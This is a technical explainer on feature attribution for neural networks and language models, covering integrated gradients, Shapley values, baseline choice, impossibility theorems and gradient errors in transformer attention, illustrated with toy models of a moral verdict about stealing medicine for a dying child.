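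IG satisfies all six axioms. It satisfies implementation invariance because it depends only on the function's gradients, which are the same however a network computes that function. It satisfies linearity because derivatives and integrals are linear. It satisfies sensitivity (b) because a feature with no effect has a gradient of zero all along the line. It preserves symmetry because two interchangeable features with equal values have equal gradients at every point on the line. Sensitivity (a) follows from completeness. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for every other feature, so the whole change in output is attributed to the one that differs.

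Plain gradients violate sensitivity (a), as the saturation example shows. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation, which alter the backward pass through ReLUs, also violate it. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. When $x_1$ is above 1, raising $x_2$ from 0 lowers the output until it reaches zero, but both methods give $x_2$ a score of zero for every input.

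DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass credit backwards one layer at a time, and they break implementation invariance. The network above computes the same function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. With the input $(3, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives the two features 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Each pair adds up to the output of 1, so checking completeness would not catch the discrepancy.

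Linearity is useful on a moral prompt because subtracting one answer's IG map from the other's gives the contrastive map, as with gradient times input. The dummy axiom rarely applies, because almost every token in a transformer can influence the output a little.

Sensitivity (a) applies when the prompt and the baseline differ in only one word. If the baseline is the earlier prompt with "dying" changed to "sleepy", then "dying" gets a score of exactly 1.5, the whole difference in log-odds, and every other word gets zero. But we can get that number without integrated gradients, by running the model on both prompts and subtracting.

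Implementation invariance keeps accidents of training out of the scores, such as which of many equivalent sets of weights the network ended up with. But it also means IG cannot distinguish between two networks that compute the same function in different ways, even if only one of them forms an internal representation of the child's need.

### The Shapley value takes the edges

The Shapley value satisfies similar axioms for features that are either present or absent. If $N$ is the set of $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, feature $i$ gets

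$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to those in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. To apply the formula to a model with a baseline, one sets each absent feature to its baseline value.

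Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that, for games in which each player is either present or absent, only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom together. But embeddings vary continuously, and for continuous inputs infinitely many methods satisfy the same four axioms, according to *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019).

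The relation between integrated gradients (IG) and the Shapley value is easiest to see with two features, where the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. The Shapley value averages over the two routes along the edges, each of which changes one feature completely before the other. IG follows the diagonal, changing both at once. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by dividing each feature's change into many small steps and computing Shapley values for the steps. As the steps get smaller, the random routes concentrate around the diagonal and the result approaches IG. Economists had derived the same formula decades earlier as a way of sharing costs, called the Aumann–Shapley method.

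IG and the Shapley value can disagree sharply. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input $(1, 3)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, the smaller feature, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Suppose a model's leniency towards a theft were limited by the weaker of two considerations, the urgency of the need and the thief's lack of alternatives. IG would credit only the weaker consideration, while the Shapley value would credit both equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

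### Is integrated gradients the only method that fits?

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) argued for IG in two steps. It first claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom. It then claimed that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. It acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all the axioms. Later work found mistakes in both steps.

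Lerma and Lucas examined the second. For $f = x_1 x_2$, with a path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the score of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. A curved path can violate symmetry by dividing the square unequally. But the axiom applies only to features with equal starting values and equal ending values. In other cases, the path can curve without violating the axiom, and Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that uses curved paths in exactly those cases. They described the rule as artificial and saw no reason to use it instead of straight lines.

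The problem with the first step, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, was that it relied on a theorem from work on cost sharing. That theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for a neural network, whose output can fall as well as rise. Without them, attributions along a path that overshoots and doubles back also satisfy the four axioms, even though they can be negative for a function that never decreases in any feature. The same gap affected a uniqueness proof by Sundararajan and Najmi.

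Lundstrom and colleagues closed the gap by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly those that average attributions over paths on which no feature's value reverses direction. Both IG and the Shapley value belong to this family.

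To single out IG takes more. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved four theorems that do so:

- Among single paths on which no feature turns back, IG is the only one that preserves symmetry and is unaffected by a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
- Among attribution methods in general, IG alone satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, indifference to units and proportionality. Proportionality concerns functions that depend only on the sum of the features. With a baseline of zero, each feature's credit must then be proportional to its value.
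- Symmetric monotonicity can replace the last three of those axioms if the dummy axiom joins the list. It says that if one feature's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere between baseline and input, its score per unit of change must be at least as large too. The comparison extends to features of two different functions.
- IG is also the only method that divides a product of powers according to the exponents and extends this rule to other functions through their polynomial approximations. With a baseline of zero, it gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 of the credit for $x_1^{100}x_2$. The Shapley value gives it half.

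These are sound uniqueness results, but each depends on accepting an extra condition. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for investors dividing a return than for a model's inputs. Proportionality is even harder to justify for a moral verdict, since harm and need have no common unit like a dollar. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that there is unlikely to be a single best attribution method.

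Recent work treats the path as the main remaining choice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, proved that for a fixed path, a set of reasonable axioms allows only one way to divide the credit along it. They call completeness "necessary but not sufficient", because it holds for any path. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) checks the axioms for another path method, based on a causal graph, and accepts that the method fails one of them. So a researcher who reports that a method "satisfies the axioms" has said little about whether its path and baseline suit the question.

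### A theft and a dying child

A small invented model shows what this means for a moral verdict. Let $s$ be 1 if there is a theft and 0 if not, and let $m$ be 1 if a dying child needs the medicine and 0 if not. The log-odds of "justified" against "wrong" is

$$f(s, m) = -2s + 3sm$$

The log-odds is −2 for a theft without the child, a strong lean towards "wrong", and 1 for a theft for the child, a lean towards "justified". With no theft there is nothing to judge, so the log-odds is 0 with or without the child.

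With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the line to $(1, 1)$ passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, so the scores are

$$\mathrm{IG}_s = \int_0^1 (-2 + 3\alpha)\,d\alpha = -0.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_m = \int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 1.5$$

They add up to the output of 1, as completeness requires. The Shapley value gives the same numbers, because both methods split the product $sm$ equally. Other methods and baselines give different ones:

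| Method | Theft ($s$) | Dying child ($m$) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in log-odds when the feature is removed | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| IG, baseline of no theft and no child | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| IG, baseline of a theft without the child | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| IG, baseline of the child without a theft | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the theft lowers the log-odds from 1 to 0, but the theft's IG score with the first baseline is −0.5. A reader who used that score to predict the effect of removal would expect the log-odds to rise. Gradient times input matches the effects of removal exactly, because this function is linear in each feature separately, but it counts the interaction twice, so its scores add up to 4 when the output is 1.

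All of the calculations are correct. A baseline with a theft but no child fits the question of why the model excuses this theft when it condemns others. Both cases contain a theft, so the child gets all the credit. A baseline with a dying child but no theft fits the question of what stealing adds once a child is dying, and the theft then counts in favour of "justified". The theft's score is negative, zero or positive depending on the baseline, even though the model and the case stay the same.

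### What should the baseline be?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying an alternative input for comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that carries no information and gives an output near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output itself. They used a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings for text. No real word has an all-zero embedding, but they observed that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. It is a separate question whether an all-zero baseline, and the straight line from it to the input, suit a transformer's embeddings.

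The output at a blank baseline may be far from zero when the target is a log-odds. Suppose the medicine prompt has log-odds of 1.1 and the blank prompt has −0.9, perhaps because "wrong" is the more common word in the model's training text. The IG scores then add up to 2.0, and part of that total offsets the model's default answer of "wrong". Anyone who publishes a heatmap should therefore report $f(x')$ as well as $f(x)$.

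A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero. This can hide important features. In an example from Lundstrom and colleagues, a blackbird's black pixels get no credit when the baseline is a black image. It can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that shares the applicant's unchangeable features, such as age, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant can change. For the medicine prompt, a baseline that keeps "is morally" would give the cue word a score of zero and leave the credit to the words that describe the case.

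Averaging over many baselines avoids depending on a single one, but the scores then add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average baseline output. In the toy model, averaging the last two rows of the table gives scores of 0.5 for the theft and 1.5 for the child. These averages combine the answers to two separate questions, and someone who sees only the averages cannot recover either answer.

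Filling each gap with words that fit the context can give credit to a feature the function ignores, as Janzing and colleagues show for Shapley values. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the two features are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. If an experimenter guesses a missing $x_1$ from $x_2$, then $x_2$ gets a score of 0.25 when both features are 1. If the experimenter samples $x_1$ without looking at $x_2$, then $x_2$ gets a score of zero.

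When a language model fills in a missing "dying" from the rest of the medicine prompt, it guesses from context. The word "medicine" makes illness a likely guess, so "medicine" could get credit even if the model under study ignored that word. Janzing and colleagues therefore recommend sampling the missing features without regard to those that remain. According to Sarpong and Commey, other researchers object that this produces inputs unlike anything in the data. Deleting words from a moral prompt has the same problem.

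### Two moral views with the same scores

Even a well-chosen baseline leaves a gap, because one number per feature cannot describe how the features combine. Compare the toy model with a second one in which the two features simply add:

$$h(s, m) = -0.5s + 1.5m$$

With the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives the theft −0.5 and the child 1.5 in both models, and both have an output of 1 for the medicine case. In the first model, stealing lowers the log-odds by 2 when there is no dying child and raises it by 1 when there is, so the child's need reverses the effect of the theft. In the second, the theft is a mild wrong that the child's need outweighs. Philosophers would call these different moral views, and the models' outputs differ in other cases. For a theft without the child, the log-odds is −2 in the first model and −0.5 in the second.

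In the first model, the theft's score of −0.5 is the average of its effect without the child, −2, and its effect with the child, 1. No comparison between two cases gives −0.5. Completeness ensures that the scores include the 3 units from the interaction, and the equal split adds 1.5 to each feature's score, but the scores don't show that the features interacted.

Scores for pairs of features can reveal whether the effect of one feature depends on another. Sarpong and Commey describe Integrated Hessians, which measures this dependence by applying the idea of IG twice. The theft and the child get a pair score of 0.75 in each order in the first model and zero in the second. However, a prompt with 50 tokens has 1,225 pairs, and a consideration such as urgent need may depend on more than two words. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that they had not addressed interactions between features or the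 logic a network uses.

Removing the theft from the medicine case lowers the log-odds by 1 in the first model but raises them by 0.5 in the second. The two models have identical IG scores, so a reader could not tell from them which change would occur. An impossibility theorem extends this limitation to complete and linear attribution methods in general.

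## Can attribution scores predict what would change the answer?

People who read a heatmap tend to use it to predict how the model would answer a changed prompt. For example, if "dying" has a high score in favour of "justified", they may infer that the model would be less likely to call the theft justified if the child were less ill. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that such predictions can be no better than random guessing. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients (IG) and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-value methods. It assumes a "moderately rich" class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

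### Two functions with the same score

Two functions of one variable are enough to show the problem:

$$F(x) = x, \qquad G(x) = 4x - 3x^2$$

Take $x = 1$ as the input and $x' = 0$ as the baseline. Both functions rise from 0 to 1 between these points. There is only one feature to receive the credit, so every complete method gives it a score of 1 for both functions. Yet a small increase in $x$ raises $F$ and lowers $G$:

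| | $F$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| IG score at $x = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Output at $x = 0.9$ | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| Output at $x = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Output at $x = 1.1$ | 1.10 | 0.77 |
| Slope at $x = 1$ | 1 | −2 |

The slope of $G$ is $4 - 6x$, which falls from 4 at $x = 0$ to −2 at $x = 1$, crossing zero at $x = 2/3$. Its average over the interval is 1, the same as the constant slope of $F$, and IG depends only on the average. The score correctly describes the change from 0 to 1, but it does not reveal whether the function is rising or falling at $x = 1$.

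The plain gradient does separate the two functions, since it is 1 for $F$ and −2 for $G$. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that the plain gradient can succeed at local questions where IG fails. IG was designed to fix a fault in the plain gradient, which is zero wherever a function has flattened out. But that zero is the right answer about a small change, while the IG score is the right answer about going all the way back to the baseline.

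### Why no test on the scores can beat guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. Someone uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether a small increase in feature $i$ would raise the output. The test can be any rule for answering the question from the scores, including one that is partly random.

Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the test returns "yes" when the scores are $s$. Let $H_1$ be the set of models for which "yes" is correct and $H_0$ the set for which "no" is correct. The test's sensitivity is its probability of being right on the least favourable model in $H_1$, and its specificity is the same thing for $H_0$:

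$$\text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(A(f)), \qquad \text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big[1 - h(A(f))\big]$$

Here $A(f)$ is the full list of scores that the method gives to model $f$ at a fixed input. The theorem is that, for a complete and linear method and a rich enough class of models,

$$\text{Sens} + \text{Spec} \le 1$$

A perfect test would reach 2. A coin toss that ignores the scores reaches 1 (0.5 + 0.5), as does a rule that always returns "yes" (1 + 0). So when performance is measured on the worst models, no method that uses the scores can beat a guess made without them.

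The proof uses $F$ and $G$. Both functions have a score of 1, so the test returns "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both. The right answer for $F$ is "yes", so the sensitivity is at most $p$. The right answer for $G$ is "no", so the specificity is at most $1 - p$. Giving the test the model's output as well would not help, because $F(1)$ and $G(1)$ are equal.

The general argument builds such a pair for any input and any feature. It can use models that are sums of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. By linearity, we can score each function separately, and by completeness, feature $j$'s score is $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x_j')$. Suppose that near the input, $f_i$ rises in one model and falls in the other. We can keep both curves the same near the input and reshape them closer to the baseline until the total change in $f_i$ is equal in both models. If the other one-feature functions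 are identical, every score matches, so no test based on these scores can tell the models apart.

This construction needs a class of models flexible enough to combine one behaviour near the input with another elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions with only a few pieces are flexible enough, and ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions. The baseline also has to lie outside the region the question is about. If it were inside, the score would reflect how the model's output changes between two points in that region, which is information about the region.

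### What a high score on "dying" permits

Suppose a single number $x$ measures how ill the child is, with 0 for healthy, 2/3 for seriously ill and 1 for dying. The log-odds of "justified" against "wrong" could follow either $F$ or $G$. A model that follows $F$ becomes steadily more lenient towards stealing as the illness gets worse. A model that follows $G$ is most lenient when the child is seriously ill and less so when the child is dying, perhaps because it has learned that medicine often comes too late for the dying.

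Both models have log-odds of 1 for the original prompt, and IG gives the illness a score of 1 in both. Changing "dying" to "seriously ill" lowers the log-odds to 0.67 in the first model and raises them to 1.33 in the second. Someone who had only the heatmap couldn't tell which change to expect. Many people would still predict a decrease because it fits their own view of the case, and they would mistakenly credit the heatmap for that prediction.

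A high score supports a narrower claim about the change from the baseline to the prompt. If the baseline and prompt differ by one word, that claim only compares two cases whose answers we already know. With a blank baseline, the score may not even match the effect of removing the feature, as the two toy models of theft showed.

A low score also doesn't mean that changing the input would leave the output unchanged. The function $4x - 4x^2$ is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so IG with a baseline of 0 gives $x$ a score of zero at $x = 1$. But lowering $x$ to 0.9 raises the output to 0.36. This matters when someone uses a heatmap to check a model for bias. If the medicine prompt gave the child's nationality and the heatmap left that word blank, the model's verdict could still depend on nationality.

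### Trained networks and a more direct method

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also includes experiments that test whether the failure occurs in trained neural networks, not only in functions that someone could construct. The networks were trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and IG were often close to random guessing at tasks that included finding spurious features and recourse, which means working out what someone could change to get a different decision. The failure therefore occurs in ordinary trained networks, but none of the datasets consisted of text, so the experiments don't show how common it is in language models.

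Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has stated exactly what they want to know about a model, running it repeatedly on altered inputs can work better than many complex attribution methods.

Someone with a long list of acceptable rewordings of the medicine prompt can test a random sample to see whether any reverse the verdict. If a fraction $q$ of the rewordings reverse it, the probability that none of $n randomly chosen ones does is $(1 - q)^n$. With $q = 0.05$ and $n = 60$, this is about 0.046. Sixty runs therefore give a more than 95% chance of finding at least one reversal when 5% of the rewordings cause one, whatever shape the model's function has. A single IG heatmap can require as many gradient calculations, each of which takes more compute than a plain run.

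Running the model repeatedly on reworded prompts also has limits. The result covers only the kinds of rewording on the list, and a mistake in the list, such as an edit that changes the moral facts, carries over into the conclusion. The method also requires a question, and people often make a heatmap because they do not yet know what to ask. Using the heatmap to choose which words to edit is compatible with the theorem, provided that the conclusion is based on the results of the edits rather than on the heatmap.

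### How often would the prediction be wrong?

The theorem concerns the worst models in a class, and a single pair like $F$ and $G$ is enough to prove it. Someone reading a heatmap from one trained model needs to know how often the scores mislead on models that training actually produces, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

How well a score predicts the effect of a change can vary a great deal, even among simple functions. The functions $f(x) = ax + bx^2$ include both $F$ and $G$, so the impossibility result applies to this class. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. At $x = 1$, the IG score is $a + b$ and the slope is $a + 2b$. These have opposite signs in only about 10% of cases, so a reader who used the sign of the score to predict whether a small increase in $x$ would raise or lower $f$ would be right about 90% of the time.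 If higher powers of $x$ are added, with coefficients drawn in the same way, the error rate never exceeds one in six.

If we add a ripple to each function, too small to see on a graph but very steep, with its direction at $x = 1$ chosen at random, the scores barely change. But the slope at $x = 1$ now comes almost entirely from the ripple, and the error rate goes to about one half. So the same method can be quite reliable or worthless depending on how smooth the model is. Bilodeau and colleagues studied an average case as well as the worst one, and found that scores could have the wrong sign there too.

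Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out what a user must know about a model for an explanation to be useful. The user starts with a class of possible models and learns the model's output on one input, which rules some of them out. An explanation then counts as informative if it rules out a pattern of outputs on other inputs that was still possible given the known output.

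By this standard, gradients carry no information about differentiable functions in general. A function can bend within a tiny neighbourhood of the input to produce any gradient there, and still do anything on the other inputs that the user cares about. So even the plain gradient, which distinguished $F$ from $G$, is unreliable for changes larger than infinitesimal. Capping the functions' steepness or collecting any finite number of explanations does not help. Even with heatmaps for a thousand moral prompts, a user could not rule out any behaviour on the next prompt with certainty.

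What does help is a limit on how fast the gradient can change. If the slope can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of $x$, then the slope at $x = 1$ can differ from the average slope between 0 and 1 by at most

$$\int_0^1 \beta\,(1 - \alpha)\,d\alpha = \frac{\beta}{2}$$

An IG score of 1 then guarantees a positive slope at the input whenever $\beta$ is below 2. For $G$ the slope changes by 6 per unit, so $\beta$ is 6 and the score guarantees only that the slope is at least $1 - 3 = -2$, which is its actual value. A heatmap should therefore include a value for $\beta$. Günther and colleagues restrict their proofs to tabular data and leave text and language models to future work, so they give no value for a transformer.

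Smoothness is not a safe assumption for language models. Mohammadi's invisible characters moved a model's answer to the flight question up and then down again. But inserting a character differs from slightly changing an embedding, so this result doesn't measure $\beta$.

Günther and colleagues set a standard of certainty, but they accept that an explanation that sometimes misleads can still be a helpful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code. They object to relying on such an explanation where a person has a right to a dependable answer.

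### A test on trained language models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured something close to how well attribution scores typically predict what would change an answer. They had three open language models with seven or eight billion parameters answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted how each of them would answer a different question about the same passage. It did this once without any explanation of the original answer and once with one, and the gain in accuracy shows how much the explanation helped.

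Naming the highest-scoring word barely changed the share of exactly correct predictions (−0.3 percentage points for Llama 3, −1.1 for Mistral and +0.6 for Qwen 2.5). Naming the highest-scoring sentence raised it by 16.9, 9.9 and 14.7 points, respectively. Also naming the second- and third-highest-scoring sentences increased the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, while naming more words still added very little.

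This isn't a test of gradients, because the scores came from a method that alters the input and measures how the output changes. Predicting the answer to a new question is also a different task from predicting the effect of a changed word. Still, the result shows that attribution scores for a real language model can hold usable information about its other answers, which the impossibility theorem alone might lead a reader to doubt. But that information was in sentence-level scores, and a token heatmap colours individual words. A sentence-level map of the medicine prompt would be one block of colour, because the prompt is a single short sentence.

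Some of the gain may also reflect the passage more than the model. Hong and Roth found that Llama's written reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the task was to predict Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was to predict the other two models, so much of what helped was evidently not specific to Llama. They did not report this comparison for sentence scores, but a highlighted sentence could well help in a similar way, by pointing to the part of the text that any competent reader would use.

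### One model or many retrained ones?

Another impossibility result is easy to confuse with this one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when some features are correlated, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. Here "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up.

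The proof assumes that training can produce models that differ in which of two words matters more. Suppose "dying" matters more than "child" in one model, and "child" matters more in a second model trained identically except for the random seed. A complete ranking must put one of the words first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is wrong about one of them.

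Correlated features make such disagreements likely, because a model can rely on either one and perform equally well. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a standard breast cancer dataset, in which the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. SHAP ranked these two features in opposite orders in 48% of the comparisons between models. But correlation doesn't always make rankings unstable. A set of consumer loans had three pairs of correlated features, and their rankings were stable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

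A ranking can still be correct for one fixed model. Caraker and colleagues list using a single, unchanging model as one way to escape their theorem. Someone who has the model's weights can find out whether "dying" or "child" has the higher score, and retraining doesn't affect that answer. The theorem applies when the claim is about a kind of model, for instance that chatbots trained on certain data give more weight to the illness than to the child's age. It also applies when a company replaces a model with a retrained version and keeps the old explanation. Averaging the scores over 25 or more training runs gives a stable result but reports interchangeable features as tied. This is practical for small tabular models but hardly practical for a large language model.

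Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model's behaviour can vary while the scores stay fixed, whereas Caraker and colleagues show that the scores can vary between equally good models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that having both completeness and linearity does not make the scores predictive. The later paper blurs the difference between the two theorems by summarising this result as a proof that the two properties "cannot coexist", although IG has both.

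There is little evidence on retraining for text. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on a sentiment task with five random seeds, then compared the importance of neighbouring words in ten sentences. For 14.5% of the word pairs, the importance ranking changed in more than a tenth of the comparisons between seeds, and for "not" and "bad" it changed in 40%. They measured importance by attention weights, which are neither gradients nor Shapley values, and they call the result preliminary.

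## Why do gradients misjudge tokens in transformers?

The impossibility theorem applies to flexible functions of every kind. Transformers have further weaknesses that come from their design, starting with attention.

An attention head compares a query vector from its own position with a key vector from each token position $j$ it can attend to, which gives a score $a_j$. A softmax turns these scores into weights $s_j$, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors. The weights add up to 1, so any weight that one token loses goes to the others.

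### Two mentions of the child

Suppose the medicine prompt becomes "A child is dying. Stealing medicine for the child is morally", and one attention head at "morally" gives a weight of 0.45 to each mention of the child and 0.10 to the full stop. The two mentions carry nearly the same content, and each adds 2 per unit of weight to the log-odds in favour of "justified". The full stop adds nothing, so the head adds $0.45 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 2 = 1.8$ in total.

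If we block the head's attention to the first mention, the remaining weights grow to 0.82 and 0.18, and the head still adds 1.64. Blocking the second mention instead has the same small effect. Blocking both removes the whole 1.8.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and show that it makes gradients small too. Let $g_k$ be the rate at which the output changes with the weight $s_k$ alone. The chain rule then gives

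$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

In the example, $g$ is 2 for both mentions, so their difference is zero and only the full stop contributes to the sum. The gradient for either mention is $0.45 \times 0.10 \times 2 = 0.09$. Raising a mention's score increases its weight, but most of the added weight comes from the other mention.

Their proposition turns this into a bound. Call a position significant if its weight exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, and assume that $g$ is the same at all significant positions. Then for every significant position $j$,

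$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\right| \le \epsilon\, s_j \sum_{k:\, s_k \le \epsilon} |g_j - g_k|$$

With $\epsilon = 0.10$, the bound for the example is 0.09, which equals the gradient. The gradient approaches zero as the leftover weights shrink.

The proposition covers only the part of a token's gradient that passes through the attention scores. "Child" also affects the output through its value vector, and the gradient still flows through that path, so a heatmap would not necessarily leave both mentions blank. It is most likely to understate the words that matter because they steer attention towards "child" through the queries and keys.

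Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair among the most influential 1% of attention weights in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They found it in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on cut-offs they chose for convenience, so the counts show that self-repair is common but don't measure how much it distorts a typical heatmap.

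The small gradient has the same weakness as deleting one of two redundant words. It correctly indicates that losing one mention of the child would hardly matter, but it doesn't show whether the verdict depends on the child at all. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad, where each soldier looks innocent if we consider only what would have happened had that soldier not fired.

### Counting a word twice

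Attention also multiplies quantities that depend on the same input. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a number $X = 3$ produces a query of $4X = 12$ and a key of $5X = 15$, whose product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero removes all 180. Gradient times input gives $3 \times (4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5) = 360$, because it counts the 180 twice, once through the query and once through the key. It had the same fault in the toy model of the theft and the dying child.

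AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024), which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers, avoids this double counting. Its "uniform rule" divides the credit for a product equally between the factors, so each route in this example gets 90. An earlier adaptation of LRP treated the attention weights as constants, so words got no credit for influencing where the model attended.

Layer normalisation causes another form of self-repair. It rescales the vector at each position to a standard size, so when one contribution disappears, the others grow and partly hide its absence. Holding the scaling factor constant during the backward pass prevents this.

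Edin and colleagues combined three corrections in a method called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two such quantities, holds the normalisation factor constant, and recomputes the softmax with flatter weights during the backward pass. The flatter weights give more influence to positions with different content, so the gradients no longer cancel. To see what each correction contributed, they removed them one at a time and measured comprehensiveness (the effect of removing the highlighted words) and sufficiency (the loss when only those words remain). The averages over five models and six datasets are:

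| Version of GIM | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All three corrections | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the flatter softmax | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the fixed normalisation factor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Correcting for attention self-repair made little difference to these token scores. Double counting and layer normalisation seem to have caused much more error, at least in these classification and question-answering tasks.

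In the same study, AttnLRP had better comprehensiveness than integrated gradients (IG) in 29 of 30 combinations of model and dataset across the five Llama and Qwen models, and better sufficiency in 28. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of yes-or-no questions, its comprehensiveness was 0.61, compared with 0.40 for IG. GIM beat AttnLRP in most combinations, though often by only a few hundredths.

### Why token scores do not add up

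A reader may treat a heatmap as a sum in which each word adds its score to the verdict and deleting the word takes that amount away. A model that worked like this would have the form

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

where $w(t_i)$ is the fixed weight of a token and $b$ is a constant. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that a transformer without information about word positions cannot compute such a function, except in trivial cases.

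The proof uses texts that repeat one word, such as "dying", "dying dying" and "dying dying dying". An attention head takes a weighted average of the value vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, so the head produces the same output for all three texts. Every later layer does too, because it again receives identical vectors. If "dying" added 1 to the log-odds each time it appeared, the three texts would instead add 1, 2 and 3.

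Real transformers do have position information, which could in principle let them count the repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't learn to undo the averaging for every possible text, and they tested this on unmodified models. They trained versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts of about 15 words, labelled by an additive rule. As "perfect" was repeated more often in the test text, the correct log-odds rose steadily but the transformers' output stayed almost constant. Simple ReLU networks learned the rule fairly well.

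None of this contradicts completeness, which only compares one prompt with one baseline. An additive model would have to give the right output for every combination of words, and anyone who uses a heatmap to predict the effect of deleting a few words assumes that it does.

Leemann and colleagues propose describing each token with two numbers instead of one. In their Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), token $i$ has a value $v_i$, the log-odds it would produce alone, and an importance $c_i$, which determines its weight when other tokens are present:

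$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}}$$

Suppose "stealing" has a value of −2 and "dying" a value of 4, and both have an importance of 0. Together they give log-odds of 1, which is the average of their values rather than the sum. If the importance of "dying" rises to $\log 3$, its weight becomes three quarters and the log-odds rise to 2.5, though its value is still 4. A faint colour in an ordinary heatmap could mean that a word is neutral, or that it has a clearly positive or negative value but little importance. In one film review, for example, SLALOM gave "the" a positive value but very little importance.

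When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from a text, SLALOM predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less error than the next-best method. Its advantage was smaller when the task was only to rank the words. On a deletion test with film reviews, where lower is better, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.03, compared with 0.50 for IG and 0.54 for plain gradients. So additive scores like SHAP's can still rank words usefully, even if their sizes don't predict the output.

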